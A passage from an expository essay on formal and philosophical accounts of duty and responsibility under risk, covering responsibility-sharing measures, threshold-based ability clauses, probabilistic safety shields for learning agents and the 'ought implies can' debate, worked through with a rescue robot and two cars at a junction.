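| second car, then first car | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The shares add up to 0.88 because in either order the probability rises from 0.12 to 1. The first car has the larger share because its brakes are better, so its failure to use them made more of a difference. Mu and Najib prove that their method always divides the whole attributable value, gives equal shares to agents who contribute equally, and gives nothing to an agent who contributes nothing.

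With two agents, the Shapley value is closely related to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure. If actions have no cost and each car assumes the other won't brake, their formula gives the cars degrees of 0.8 and 0.4, which are the increases in risk each car causes when it switches last. When a car switches first, the other is still braking, and the increases are only 0.48 and 0.08. The Shapley value is the average of a car's two increases, so a car bears some responsibility even if the other was never going to brake.

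The same calculation applies to the beach case when both the robot and the lifeguard do nothing. The robot's share of responsibility is the average of 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is 0.525. The lifeguard's is the average of 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is 0.325. The shares add up to 0.85, the amount by which they could jointly have reduced the risk. The robot gets the larger share because it could do more, but the method ignores the fact that the lifeguard accepted the job of saving people.

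This method also assigns a car less responsibility the worse its brakes are. If the second car's brakes always failed, its share would be zero, and the first car's would rise to 0.8. If the second car could always stop, its share would be 0.6 and the first car's would be 0.4. Mu and Najib consider it reasonable for a car that could certainly have stopped to bear more of the responsibility, and it is reasonable if both owners have looked after their cars. But an owner who let the brakes wear out shouldn't bear less responsibility as a result. To prevent this, the game has to start early enough to include the decision not to repair them.

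If both cars brake and still crash, neither has any responsibility, since no choice by either could have made the crash less likely.

Mu and Najib say that they are not formalising moral responsibility, which they call extremely complex and without a clear consensus, though they hope their approach can contribute to formalising it. A share of 0.64 therefore does not by itself imply that the first car, or whoever made it, deserves 64 per cent of the blame.

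### Thresholds at the junction

We can also ask who is able to prevent the crash in the sense of PATL, whose clause Mu and Najib use in the same paper. If the first car brakes, the worst the second can do is not brake, so the first car's guaranteed harm level is 0.2. The second car's is 0.6, and together they can reach 0.12. Ability then depends on θ as follows:

| Threshold θ | Who can prevent the crash |
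|---|---|
| below 0.12 | nobody |
| at least 0.12 but below 0.2 | only the two cars together |
| at least 0.2 but below 0.6 | the first car alone, or both together |
| at least 0.6 | either car alone |

In the schema, the default clause holds for every θ below 1, because a crash is certain if neither car brakes. With θ at 0.1, nobody has a duty to prevent the crash, even though the cars could reduce the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.12 by both braking. With θ at 0.3, only the first car has a duty, although the second could reduce the probability from 1 to 0.6 by braking alone, or from 0.2 to 0.12 if the first car also brakes.

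The shares of 0.64 and 0.24 stay the same throughout the table because they don't depend on θ. They describe the second car better than a threshold of 0.3 does, since its braking matters, though less than the first car's. Unlike the rows of the table, however, the shares don't show which cars have to brake.

### Active and passive responsibility

An earlier logic, PATL+R, measures responsibility differently. In *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu, Najib and Oren (2025) add two notions from Parker and colleagues to PATL. An agent has active responsibility for an outcome if, given what it did, the others could not have avoided the outcome. As before, it has passive responsibility if it could have avoided the outcome given what the others did. At the junction, both cars have passive responsibility for the crash, because either might have stopped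 if it had braked. Neither has active responsibility, because the other might have stopped.

In their example, two agents try to catch a ball. If both go for it, they collide, and if both hold back, it drops. If the first agent holds back, then whatever the second does, either the ball drops or the second catches it. The first agent therefore has active responsibility for the fact that one of these two things happened. If both go for the ball, each has passive responsibility for the collision, since either could have held back.

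PATL+R defines the degree of each notion as a ratio of probabilities. An agent's degree of passive responsibility for an outcome is the probability that the outcome is avoided and the other agents act as they actually did, divided by the total probability that the outcome is avoided. Suppose each agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go for the ball. There are then three equally likely ways to avoid a collision: only the first agent holds back, only the second does, or both do. The second agent goes for the ball, as it actually did, only in the first case, so the first agent's degree of passive responsibility for the collision is 1/3.

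This ratio doesn't measure how far the agent could have lowered the chance of harm. Once the second agent goes for the ball, the first can reduce the probability of a collision from 1 to 0 by holding back, a difference of 1, not 1/3. So the ratio is less useful for measuring the degree of preventability than the other measures are. In their later paper, Mu and Najib point out that PATL+R neither uses counterfactual reasoning nor guarantees a fair division of responsibility.

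PATL+R adds a way to use responsibility in planning. An agent can weigh its responsibility for an outcome against its reward, and Mu and colleagues show how to compute a Nash equilibrium for agents who do this. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

### Doing what is best in expectation

These measures all concern responsibility. Another line of work addresses duty directly, and needs no threshold because it defines an agent's duty as taking its best action. In *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2022) developed such a logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism, for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process, a stochastic game with one player, whose reward depends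 on the states it reaches.

The logic adapts stit theory to this model. Each action has an expected value, calculated on the assumption that the agent will also make the best choices later on. The optimal actions are those with the highest expected value. The definition of duty is then:

- An agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

In their worked example, an agent can take a gamble worth 10 or 5 with equal probability, or move on to a second choice between a certain 7 and a gamble worth 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 otherwise. The later gamble has an expected value of 6.8, so an agent that moved on would take the 7. The first gamble has an expected value of 7.5, so taking it is the only optimal action at the start. The agent ought to see to whatever is true under both outcomes of that gamble. It has no obligation to get the 10, since the gamble doesn't guarantee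 it, but it ought to ensure that the probability of getting the 10 is at least 0.5.

On the beach, let survival be worth 1 and drowning 0, and again suppose that the lifeguard acts nine times in ten. There is only one player, so the prediction about the lifeguard has to be included in the probabilities. Waiting has an expected value of 0.46, the float 0.7 and the call 0.895. The robot therefore ought to call, and it ought to ensure that the swimmer survives with probability at least 0.895. It isn't true that it ought to ensure he survives with probability at least 0.9, because none of its actions achieves this.

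Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that "ought implies can" is valid in their logic, so it needs no separate ability test. This is because an agent's duties are whatever its best available actions guarantee, and it can always do what its available actions guarantee. A probability may still appear in a duty, but as part of what the agent has to ensure, not as a condition for having a duty at all. If the best the robot could do were to lower the chance of drowning from 0.99 to 0.98, it would still have to do so.

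The logic resembles that of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, which also bases duties on expected value. But their probabilities represent an agent's beliefs, while those in a Markov decision process describe how the agent's environment behaves.

What the robot "ought" to do depends as much on the rewards as on the probabilities. Suppose the swimmer's survival is worth V, and subtract the earlier penalties of 1 for the float and 6 for the call. The expected values are 0.46V for waiting, 0.7V − 1 for the float and 0.895V − 6 for the call. If V is 2, the robot ought to wait. If V is 10, it ought to throw the float, and if V is 100, it ought to call. In the logic, all three are equally genuine obligations. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas intend this, because they want to find out which norms a trained agent implicitly follows. They stress that the logic's name doesn't commit it to a particular ethical theory.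 They give the example of a self-driving car whose rewards permit it to endanger others to protect its passengers, which a designer would want to discover before the car was on the road.

The definition also produces many trivial obligations. Under it, an agent ought to see to anything bound to be true, including that it starts in its starting state. A system may have thousands of obligations, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use feedback from a designer to find the interesting ones. For duties to prevent harm, the default clause would again remove some of the trivial ones.

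An agent built for some other job needs a way to keep its duties separate from that job. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the agent a mission, such as travelling quickly from one place to another, and make it satisfy an obligation while carrying out the mission. The obligation, written in the same logic, comes from maximising a second, implicit value function. Their method improves the agent's policy step by step until it reaches a local maximum, where no small change that respects the obligation would serve the mission better. A robot delivering ice creams along the beach would then try to deliver them quickly, but only in ways consistent with calling the lifeguard when someone is drowning.

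### Whether a duty can do without a line

The best argument for degrees is that any threshold is arbitrary. If θ is 0.1, a robot that can reduce the swimmer's chance of drowning to 0.1 has a duty to save him, but a robot that can only reduce it to 0.105 does not. The difference is one swimmer in two hundred. No fact about drowning makes 0.1 the right threshold for being able to prevent it, and it seems wrong for so small a difference to decide whether a robot may stand and watch.

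The degree of preventability also changes little when the agent's beliefs change little. When θ was 0.15, believing that the lifeguard acts only four times in five removed the robot's duty. The same belief lowers the degree only from 0.435 to 0.42, because the chance of drowning becomes 0.58 if the robot waits and 0.16 if it calls. A robot therefore gains almost nothing by exaggerating other people's laziness.

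But a degree of 0.42 doesn't determine whether the robot must call. Degrees make sense after the event, because blame can be mild or severe and a court can divide damages between several people. Beforehand, though, the robot can only call or not call. If every degree above zero creates a duty, the robot would again have to drag the wading man ashore. If only larger degrees do, there is a threshold again, though it now applies to how much the agent can reduce the risk rather than how much risk remains.

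Defenders of degrees can reply that the robot should weigh the degree of preventability against the burdens of the rescue, including the burden on a bather who doesn't want to be rescued. Agents in an expected-value logic do roughly this, as do the responsibility-aware agents of Mu and Najib. This improves on a fixed θ because it explains why an agent should run a small errand to reduce a risk slightly but needn't give up its life to do so. Anyone who holds that duties have limits needs some way of comparing risks with burdens anyway.

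The comparison needs an exchange rate, though, and the choice of rate matters as much as the choice of θ. Suppose that braking delays each car at the junction by 1 unit, that each unit of responsibility counts as w units of delay, and that the damage from a crash isn't counted. If w is 2, the first car brakes, because its share of responsibility if both cars drove on would be 0.64, which counts as 1.28 units of delay. The second car then drives on, because its share is only 0.08 when the first car brakes, which counts as 0.16 units. This equilibrium has a 0.2 chance of a crash. The second car would also brake, lowering the chance to 0.12, only if w were above 12.5.

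## What a threshold does to the set of duties

Much of the appeal of a fixed threshold is that it can be applied without deciding how much burden a given risk justifies. But the same threshold has opposite effects depending on where it appears in a rule.

A designer might use a threshold to limit the risk a machine imposes on other people. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving taxi whose chance of hitting another car must not exceed 0.5 per cent. A lower limit is stricter for the taxi, which may have to slow down or take a quieter road. But lowering θ in the ability clause of the schema leaves the agent with fewer duties, because fewer harms count as preventable. Requiring a guarantee excused the robot from saving the swimmer for the same reason.

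The two rules differ most when every available action leaves the chance of harm above the limit. The rule that caps imposed risk then forbids every action, while the ability clause requires nothing. Jansen and colleagues warn that a machine under such a cap may have no permitted action. If both rules use the same θ, a designer who lowers it to make a robot safer may make the robot drive more carefully but also make it less helpful in a rescue.

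On the beach, the effect of θ on ability looks like this, leaving aside what the lifeguard could do by himself:

| Threshold θ | Who can prevent the drowning |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | nobody |
| at least 0.05 but below 0.105 | the robot and the lifeguard together |
| at least 0.105 but below 0.3 | also the robot alone, if the lifeguard acts nine times in ten as predicted |
| at least 0.3 | also the robot alone, whatever the lifeguard does |

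Lowering θ from 0.3 to 0.04 in order to protect swimmers better would remove the robot's duty to save a man and leave nobody with a duty to save him.

A high θ can also remove the duty, through the default clause. If the lifeguard acts nine times in ten, the swimmer's chance of drowning is 0.54 when the robot waits, so the swimmer doesn't count as being in danger if θ is 0.54 or above. The robot has a duty only when θ is at least 0.105 and below 0.54. The width of that range, 0.435, is also the degree of preventability. The more preventable a harm is, therefore, the wider the range of thresholds under which the robot has a duty to prevent it.

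### Large reductions and good-enough actions

Suppose the lifeguard has gone home. The swimmer has a 0.9 chance of drowning if the robot waits and a 0.3 chance if it throws the float. With θ at 0.2, the robot has no duty to throw it, although doing so would save 60 swimmers in 100. Further along the beach, another swimmer has a 0.21 chance of drowning, which the robot can cut to 0.19. The robot does have a duty to do this, although it would save only 2 swimmers in 100.

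Raising θ to 0.3 gives the robot a duty to the first swimmer, and the float is just good enough to satisfy it. If the lifeguard comes back and again acts nine times in ten, the float still satisfies the duty, even though calling the lifeguard would leave only a 0.105 chance of drowning.

### Adding up people and days

Now suppose that two swimmers are in trouble in separate parts of the bay. Each has a 0.25 chance of drowning if the robot waits. The robot can reduce each chance to 0.09, and the two outcomes are independent. With θ at 0.1, it has a duty to each swimmer. But, as with the father and the neighbour, the combined risk is higher. The chance that at least one swimmer drowns is 1 − 0.91², or about 0.17. If θ applies to the harm "somebody drowns", the robot is unable to prevent that harm and has no duty to, although it would have that duty if only one swimmer were in trouble.

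Pooling the risks has the opposite effect on a rule that limits imposed risk. An agent that may expose one person to a 0.09 risk may not expose two people each to that risk, because the combined risk exceeds the limit.

Applying θ to each swimmer separately would keep both duties in place, but it would not limit the total number of drownings. A robot that looks after a thousand swimmers and keeps each one's chance of drowning at 0.09 would meet all its duties even though about ninety swimmers would drown.

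A similar problem arises when a small risk recurs each day. Suppose a loose rail on a pier creates a 0.001 chance each day that somebody will fall in and drown, and mending it would lower the daily chance to 0.0001. With θ at 0.1, the danger on any one day is far too small to satisfy the default clause, so the robot may leave the rail until tomorrow, when the same reasoning applies. Over 1,000 days, the chance of at least one drowning is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Mending the rail at the start would lower that to about 0.095, so a rule that counts the risk over 1,000 days gives the robot a duty to mend it.

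The duty disappears again if the rule covers a long enough span. Over 1,054 days or more, the chance of a drowning exceeds 0.1 even with the rail mended, so the robot no longer counts as able to prevent one. The duty exists only for spans of 106 to 1,053 days, and no fact about the pier makes a span in that range the right one to use.

In the version of PATL that Zhang and Pang use, a formula can limit the number of steps within which something must happen. This can make the choice of limit explicit, but whoever writes the rule still has to pick the number.

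Jansen and colleagues built a shield, a program that looks ten steps ahead to check the actions open to a learning agent and blocks those that are too risky. They note that over an unlimited span the chance of eventually breaking a safety rule is often one, and that errors in a learned model build up as the span grows. They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while avoiding ghosts. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. In larger mazes, looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep the player from being surrounded, and the shielded agent won 7 per cent of games with three ghosts and none with four.

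### Risks that are permissible one at a time

Moral philosophers have debated the same arithmetic for absolute prohibitions, which forbid a kind of act however much good it would do. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally must then say how sure one has to be that the skier isn't innocent before shooting him.

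Jackson and Smith object that the natural answer, setting a threshold, leads to paradoxical dilemmas. Huemer's (2010) *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* states the objection in a general form. Suppose two acts each have a probability just under the threshold of being the forbidden kind, and each would do enough good to be permissible whether or not one performs the other. But the probability that at least one is of the forbidden kind is above the threshold, so it is wrong to perform both. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that two rights don't make a wrong. Dropping the threshold doesn't help much, because a ban on any risk would rule out almost every action, while a ban only on acts that are certain to be of the forbidden kind would rule out almost none.

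Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, describes a version that unfolds over time, in which each week's risk of causing a child's torture is small enough to be permissible but the total eventually isn't. Lee-Stronach proves that the trouble affects every theory on which an act's own possible outcomes and their probabilities settle whether it is forbidden. No such theory can do all of the following:

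- give a verdict on every act;
- forbid some acts that might not violate the prohibition;
- permit some acts that might violate it;
- give the same verdict on morally equivalent acts, such as a series of small risks and a single large one.

One way to avoid this problem is to privilege one description of the risks, for example by always counting them by the week. The loose rail example shows how much would depend on that choice. The proof also doesn't cover theories that compare an act with the available alternatives.

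These arguments concern risks that an agent imposes, and the robot didn't loosen the rail. But the pier case has the same structure, because leaving the rail alone is permissible on each day and impermissible over 1,000 days. This raises the question of which replies to Jackson and Smith would help in the pier case.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend thresholds by grounding the prohibition in what each individual is entitled to object to. This supports a separate θ for each of the two swimmers, since neither bears the 0.17 risk that somebody drowns. The argument may also help defend a threshold if a different stranger leans on the rail every day, but not if the same man fishes from that spot every morning, because all the small risks then fall on him.

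Hawley also replied in 2008. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023), which argues for training AI systems with absolute prohibitions, lists that reply among the views that treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. On its own, treating them as zero makes the problem in the pier case worse, because if the daily risk of 0.001 counts as zero, a thousand days of it also add up to zero.

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend the view that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches, and argue that this view can handle risk with orthodox expected utility theory. Expected values work well for the pier, because each day's risk adds a little to the expected number of deaths, and the total is the same whether counted by the day or by the year. But this method adds up the risks instead of comparing each one with a threshold.

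Barrington keeps a form of threshold and suggests making it stricter once the agent has already taken some risk. Otherwise, an agent forbidden to perform an act that is certain to kill somebody could still perform *n* acts that each have a 1/*n* chance of killing. The loose rail fits this pattern, with *n* at 1,000. Counting the risk that the robot has already let people run would also stop it from escaping its duty to mend the rail by delaying. Suppose that the rule covers a fixed period of 1,000 days and the robot does nothing for the first 900. The remaining 100 days carry only a 0.095 chance of a drowning, so with θ at 0.1 the duty lapses unless the earlier risk counts towards the total.

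### Measuring the change instead of what remains

Two repairs replace the limit on remaining risk with a comparison. Under a *minimum reduction*, the agent has a duty when it can lower the chance of harm by at least a set amount from the default course. Under a *relative bound*, the agent must choose an action whose chance of harm is no more than a set multiple of the lowest chance it could achieve. The table applies both to the earlier cases, with a minimum reduction of 0.2 and a relative bound of twice the lowest chance.

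| Case | Fixed θ | Minimum reduction of 0.2 | At most double the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The float cuts 0.9 to 0.3 | no duty (θ = 0.2) | duty | duty |
| The float leaves 0.3, the call 0.105 | float is enough (θ = 0.3) | float is enough | must call |
| Two swimmers, each cut from 0.25 to 0.09 | duty to each, none to prevent "somebody drowns" (θ = 0.1) | duty to neither, but a duty to prevent "somebody drowns" | duty on either description |
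| The loose rail | duty for spans of 106 to 1,053 days (θ = 0.1) | duty for spans of about 255 days to 44 years | duty for any span up to about 19 years |

The minimum reduction is a cut-off on the degree of preventability. It takes account of the large reduction in risk that a fixed θ left out. A second swimmer now adds a duty instead of removing one, because the chance that somebody drowns falls from 0.44 to 0.17. But this improvement is lost once the group grows to seventeen such swimmers, because somebody will probably drown whatever the robot does, and the reduction drops below 0.2.

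Counting expected deaths avoids this. The robot prevents 0.16 expected deaths for each swimmer it helps, so helping two prevents 0.32 and helping seventeen prevents 2.72, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If the duty requires preventing at least 0.2 expected deaths, the rail's upper limit of 44 years also disappears, because each extra day adds 0.0009 to the expected deaths that mending it prevents. A lower limit of 223 days remains.

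A minimum reduction can also excuse the robot from easy rescues. If a swimmer has a 0.15 chance of drowning and a shout would remove the danger, the reduction is only 0.15, so the robot may stay silent. A lower minimum would fix this case, but it would also require difficult rescues that reduce the risk just as little. The right minimum seems to depend on how burdensome the rescue is, which would again require the exchange rate.

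### Bounds relative to the best action

The relative bound comes from Jansen and colleagues' shield. Let v(a) be the lowest chance of harm the agent can still reach after taking action a, and let v* be the lowest value of v(a) among the actions available. The shield allows a when:

δ × v(a) ≤ v*

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. At 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it blocks nothing. At 0.5, it allows actions with up to double the lowest chance of harm, v*. On the beach with the reliable lifeguard, v* is 0.105, so a shield with δ at 0.5 blocks the float, which leaves a 0.3 chance of harm. It would allow the float only if δ were 0.35 or below.

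Jansen and colleagues chose a relative limit because an absolute one could block every action in situations where all of them are dangerous, even if one is much safer than the rest. A relative limit always allows at least the safest action, so a robot with a duty of rescue can't be excused on the grounds that even its best action is too risky.

The relative bound is worse than the table suggests, because it works poorly when all the risks are very low or very high. Like a duty to attempt, it could keep the robot beside the man in knee-deep water. If standing there cut his chance of drowning from 0.001 to 0.0001, leaving him alone would be ten times as dangerous as the best action. At the other extreme, if the float were missing and the lifeguard wouldn't act, a call would still cut the swimmer's chance of drowning from 0.9 to 0.6. Because 0.9 is less than double 0.6, the bound would let the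 robot wait, even though calling would save three swimmers in ten.

The relative bound also does not limit the total risk over several decisions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can move on safely or accept a 0.1 chance of disaster. The third carries a 0.1 chance whatever the agent does. The total chance of disaster is therefore 0.1 if the agent takes neither optional risk, 0.19 if it takes one, and 0.271 if it takes both. If the overall limit is 0.2, the agent may take either risk but not both. A shield with δ at 0.5 allows both, because at each stage the chance of disaster from then on is 0.19 with the risky action and 0.1 with the safe one, if the agent acts as safely as possible afterward.

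Heck and colleagues' first remedy is to keep a running total of the risk the agent has taken. The allowance is the limit minus the unavoidable risk, or 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first optional risk uses 0.09 of this. The second would use another 0.081, because the agent has a 0.9 chance of reaching it and it carries a risk of 0.09. The total would then be 0.171, which exceeds the allowance, so the shield blocks the second risk.

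This account covers only what happens in one run, while a limit on total probability also depends on what the agent would have done had things gone differently. Heck and colleagues prove that this gap is unavoidable, since no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave every acceptable plan alone. In their example, the limit is 0.5, and chance sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. At each place, one action is safe and another leads to certain disaster. An agent that plans to be reckless at only one place is within the limit, but one that plans to be reckless at both will certainly meet disaster. If the shield blocks the reckless action at either place, it interferes with an agent that planned to be reckless only there, which was acceptable. If it allows the reckless action at both places, it also lets through the agent that is reckless everywhere.

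A shield can follow a rule set in advance, such as always allowing recklessness at the first place and never at the second. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if allowing any more plans would make it unsafe, and they give a method for building shields that approach saturation. A robot with a limit on total risk needs the same kind of rule. It can't judge each rescue separately, because whether it may take a risk with one swimmer depends on the risks it would take with others.

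### A threshold that falls as the harm grows

Unless they count expected deaths, all these rules give the same answer whether a harm kills one person or a thousand. One way to change this is to lower θ as the harm becomes more serious. Barrington's proposal has this effect for prohibitions. An agent multiplies the chance of violating a duty by the seriousness of the violation, then rounds the result to the nearest multiple of some unit. If killing one person counts as 1 and the unit is 0.2, any risk below 0.1 of killing one person rounds to zero, and the agent may take that risk if there is a good enough reason to. For an act that might kill ten people, the risk has to be below 0.01 to round to zero.

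Barrington argues that this is better than ignoring small probabilities altogether, since an agent that ignored them would be indifferent between a tiny risk of killing one person and the same risk of killing a billion. When two acts round to the same number, the proposal breaks the tie by ordinary expected value. A similar tie-break would help with the float and the call. If both are good enough and equally burdensome, the robot should call, because fewer people drown.

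For a duty to prevent harm, however, lowering θ for more serious harms can remove the duty. Suppose the tide has cut off a sandbank, and whoever is on it has a 0.5 chance of drowning, which the robot can reduce to 0.05. If one man is there and θ is 0.1, the robot has a duty to rescue him. If ten people are there and will all live or all drown together, θ falls to 0.01. The robot can't get the risk that low, so it counts as unable to prevent their deaths and is permitted to leave them.

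The lower figure makes sense in the default clause. A 0.02 chance that ten people will drown seems a good reason to check whether they need help, even if the same chance for one person doesn't. The mistake is to use the same number for how much danger calls for action and how much an action has to achieve. If θ appears only in the default clause, it can fall as the harm grows without excusing anyone. The ability clause can then require a minimum reduction in expected deaths. If that minimum is 0.2, the robot has a duty to one man only if it can cut his chance of drowning by at least 0.2, but for ten people who will live or die together, a cut of 0.02 is enough.

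## Whether a duty requires that success be likely

A minimum reduction of 0.2, like a fixed θ, excuses an agent from rescues that would probably achieve too little. The usual justification for such an excuse is that "ought" implies "can". But that principle specifies no minimum probability, and a lifeguard who attempts a rescue that will probably fail isn't obviously attempting something she *can't* do. How much the principle excuses depends on the reasons for accepting it and on how much "can" requires.

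### An argument for the principle

Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends it with three premises:

1. If an agent has an obligation to do something, the agent has a reason to do it.
2. If an agent has a reason to do something, doing it is a potential action of the agent.
3. If doing something is a potential action of an agent, the agent can do it.

Together these premises imply that agents are obligated to do only what they can do. The third is true by definition, because Vranas uses "potential action" to mean an action the agent can perform. He expects the second to be the controversial one, and he argues that just as reasons for belief concern things one could believe, reasons for action should concern things one could do. On this view, nobody has a reason to lift a truck with their bare hands, even if a child is underneath it.

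Vranas's argument assumes a lot, because it derives the claim about duties from a stronger claim about reasons. Gardner keeps the two claims separate. Anyone who thinks that a helpless bystander still has a reason to save a swimmer must reject Vranas's second premise, though they could accept the principle on other grounds.

Vranas defines "can" as having both the ability and the opportunity. Ability consists of the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge, and opportunity is a situation that allows the agent to use them. He writes that an agent's skills need not guarantee success "or even make it likely". For example, a chess player may have the ability to beat an opponent who usually beats her. Vranas, one of the principle's most thorough defenders, therefore rejects the reading that a duty requires success to be likely. By his definition, a robot that knows how to throw a float,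 and has one within reach, may be able to save a swimmer whom it would usually fail to save.

His definition also counts agents as able to do things they do not know they can do. He is concerned with objective obligations, which depend on the facts and not on what the agent has reason to believe. Asimov's robots behind the electric cables knew how to walk, and nothing would have stopped them, so on this definition they could have saved the man. But nobody could reasonably expect them to act on an obligation when all their evidence suggested they did not have it.

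### Duties that seem to outlast the ability

The best-known objection concerns people who make themselves unable to do what they should. Vranas opens his own paper with a student who promised an essay by nine in the morning, went to the cinema instead of writing it, and asks at 8:57 what she should do. If she no longer has an obligation because she can no longer meet it, then anyone can escape an obligation by making themselves unable to meet it, just as a robot could escape its duties on the beach by letting its battery run down.

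Vranas replies that the original obligation ends when the inability begins and that new obligations usually replace it, such as a duty to apologise. Even his opponents must accept that at 9:01 the student has no obligation to hand in an essay by nine, so the dispute is only about when the obligation ended. To show that it can end before the deadline, he describes someone who has promised to return a friend's rare book by nine but has left it in a distant country. At 8:30 she can buy the only other copy, which would satisfy the friend almost as well. She clearly ought to buy it and hand it over. If the original obligation were still in force, she would have to deliver both copies, but she is not obliged to do that.

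The example works because the second copy is a good substitute for the first, whereas nothing can replace a drowned swimmer. Vranas concedes that he has only shifted the burden of proof. The easier answer for the robot with the flat battery is that it broke its duty earlier, when it could still have recharged. We can then criticise the robot without claiming that it still has a duty to swim.

Mizrahi (2009), in *'Ought' Does Not Imply 'Can'*, tries to avoid the argument about timing. In one of his cases, a commander orders a platoon's medic to treat a wounded soldier, but the medic is paralysed by fear. Mizrahi thinks that the medic ought to treat the soldier and can't. On Vranas's definition, the medic *can*, because psychological obstacles don't count as a lack of ability. Mizrahi responds by changing the case so that heavy fire physically prevents the medic from moving. He thinks the obligation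 remains, because it comes with the job. That sounds right as a description of a medic's role, but it would be useless as an order to this medic at this moment.

Excuses seem to support both sides. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley 2024) discusses a case from the philosopher David Copp in which sharks would attack Aurelia before she could reach a drowning man. Copp thinks this shows that morality doesn't require her to rescue him. But Gardner points out that a person who offers inability as an excuse concedes that she ought to have acted, in the sense that she had conclusive reasons to act. Aurelia would therefore need an excuse only if she had such reasons.

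### Different uses of "ought"

Bradley's solution is that "ought" changes its meaning with the purpose of the conversation. He distinguishes three uses and makes a separate claim about each:

- When people use "ought" to express an ideal, it does not imply "can". Aurelia may truly say, as she watches from the beach, that she ought to save the man but can't get past the sharks.
- When people use it to deliberate or give advice, it does imply "can". The student who asks at 8:57 what to do now gets no help from hearing that she should hand in the essay.
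- When people use it to assign blame, it implies "can" unless the agent is to blame for the inability. The student has no excuse, whereas someone who had spent the past month in a coma would have one.

In the standard semantics that Bradley adopts, "you ought to do this" means that you do it in the best of the possibilities under consideration. When we talk about ideals, we consider many possibilities, including some that nobody can bring about, but when we deliberate, we consider only those the agent can bring about.

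Other philosophers weaken "implies" in "ought implies can" rather than changing "ought". Mizrahi discusses Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's view that a person who says "you ought to" sometimes merely suggests that you can, just as saying "some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there. The statement can be true even if the suggestion is false. On this view, an agent's inability never proves that it has no duty, so the ability clause of the schema would need some other support.

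Bradley's account supports an ability clause in a rule that tells an agent what to do, because such a rule is a rule for deliberation. But the clause is weak, since it excludes only cases where the agent's choice makes no difference. Bradley's argument about deliberation comes from R. M. Hare, who imagined that a gale was driving his boat towards the French shore. If Hare will land in France whatever he does, there is no point in his asking whether to land there. But if steering hard gave him a one-in-ten chance of missing the coast, he would have something to deliberate about.

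Copp's shark case is similar, since the sharks *would* attack Aurelia and stop her, so her chance of success is zero. If they would attack only seven times in ten, the case would no longer show that she has no duty. She may still be free to stay on the beach, but the natural explanation is the danger to her. Suppose instead that she could send the man a float by drone, and that the sharks would puncture the float seven times in ten. The 0.3 chance of success would then be a reason to launch the drone, and it would be strange to offer the 0.7 chance of failure as a reason not to.

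It also matters which result the agent is supposed to achieve. Buckwalter, in *Ability, Responsibility, and Global Justice*, quotes Onora O'Neill's view that nobody can oblige individuals to solve world hunger, because they lack the capability. But a person who can't end hunger can usually feed somebody, so the principle removes the duty to end hunger but not a duty to reduce it. Similarly, a robot that can't guarantee the swimmer's survival can still guarantee that his chance of drowning is lower.

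### Winning moves and reasonable chances

If any chance above zero were enough for ability, almost everyone could do almost anything. Frances Howard-Snyder argued in 1997 that the existence of a winning sequence of moves doesn't make a novice able to beat a chess champion. The novice is physically able to make each move, and might even make them all by luck, but she doesn't know which ones to make. Vranas cites Howard-Snyder and builds this kind of knowledge requirement into his definition of ability, under which a person who doesn't know how to play chess can't play it, even if she happens to move the pieces according to the rules.

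This is a good account of "can beat the champion", but the novice's tiny chance of winning may still affect her duties. Suppose a kidnapper will release a hostage if she wins, and nothing bad happens if she loses. It would be odd to tell her that she has a duty to win, but not at all odd to tell her that she has a duty to play.

Political philosophers have tried to find a standard between a bare possibility and a guarantee, because they need to know which reforms count as feasible. Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood proposed in 2007 that an action is feasible for an agent if the agent would have a reasonable probability of success given that it tried. The relevant quantity is a conditional probability:

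P(success | the agent tries)

The condition prevents unwillingness from counting as inability. Suppose a robot has a float beside it but is certain never to throw it. The probability that it will save the swimmer is zero, but the probability that it would save him if it threw the float is 0.7. Saving him is therefore feasible, despite the robot's unwillingness.

If "reasonable" means a probability of at least 1 − θ, and "trying" means using the best available strategy, this is the schema's ability clause, given a prediction of how others will behave. It therefore has the schema's difficulties with thresholds, and it also needs the default clause.

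The conditional probability also doesn't show whether the agent is able to try. Mizrahi's frightened medic would probably succeed if he tried, so treating the soldier counts as feasible for him, but his only obstacle is that he can't make himself start. Whether that should excuse him depends on which obstacles we should disregard, and we can't settle that by estimating his chance of success.

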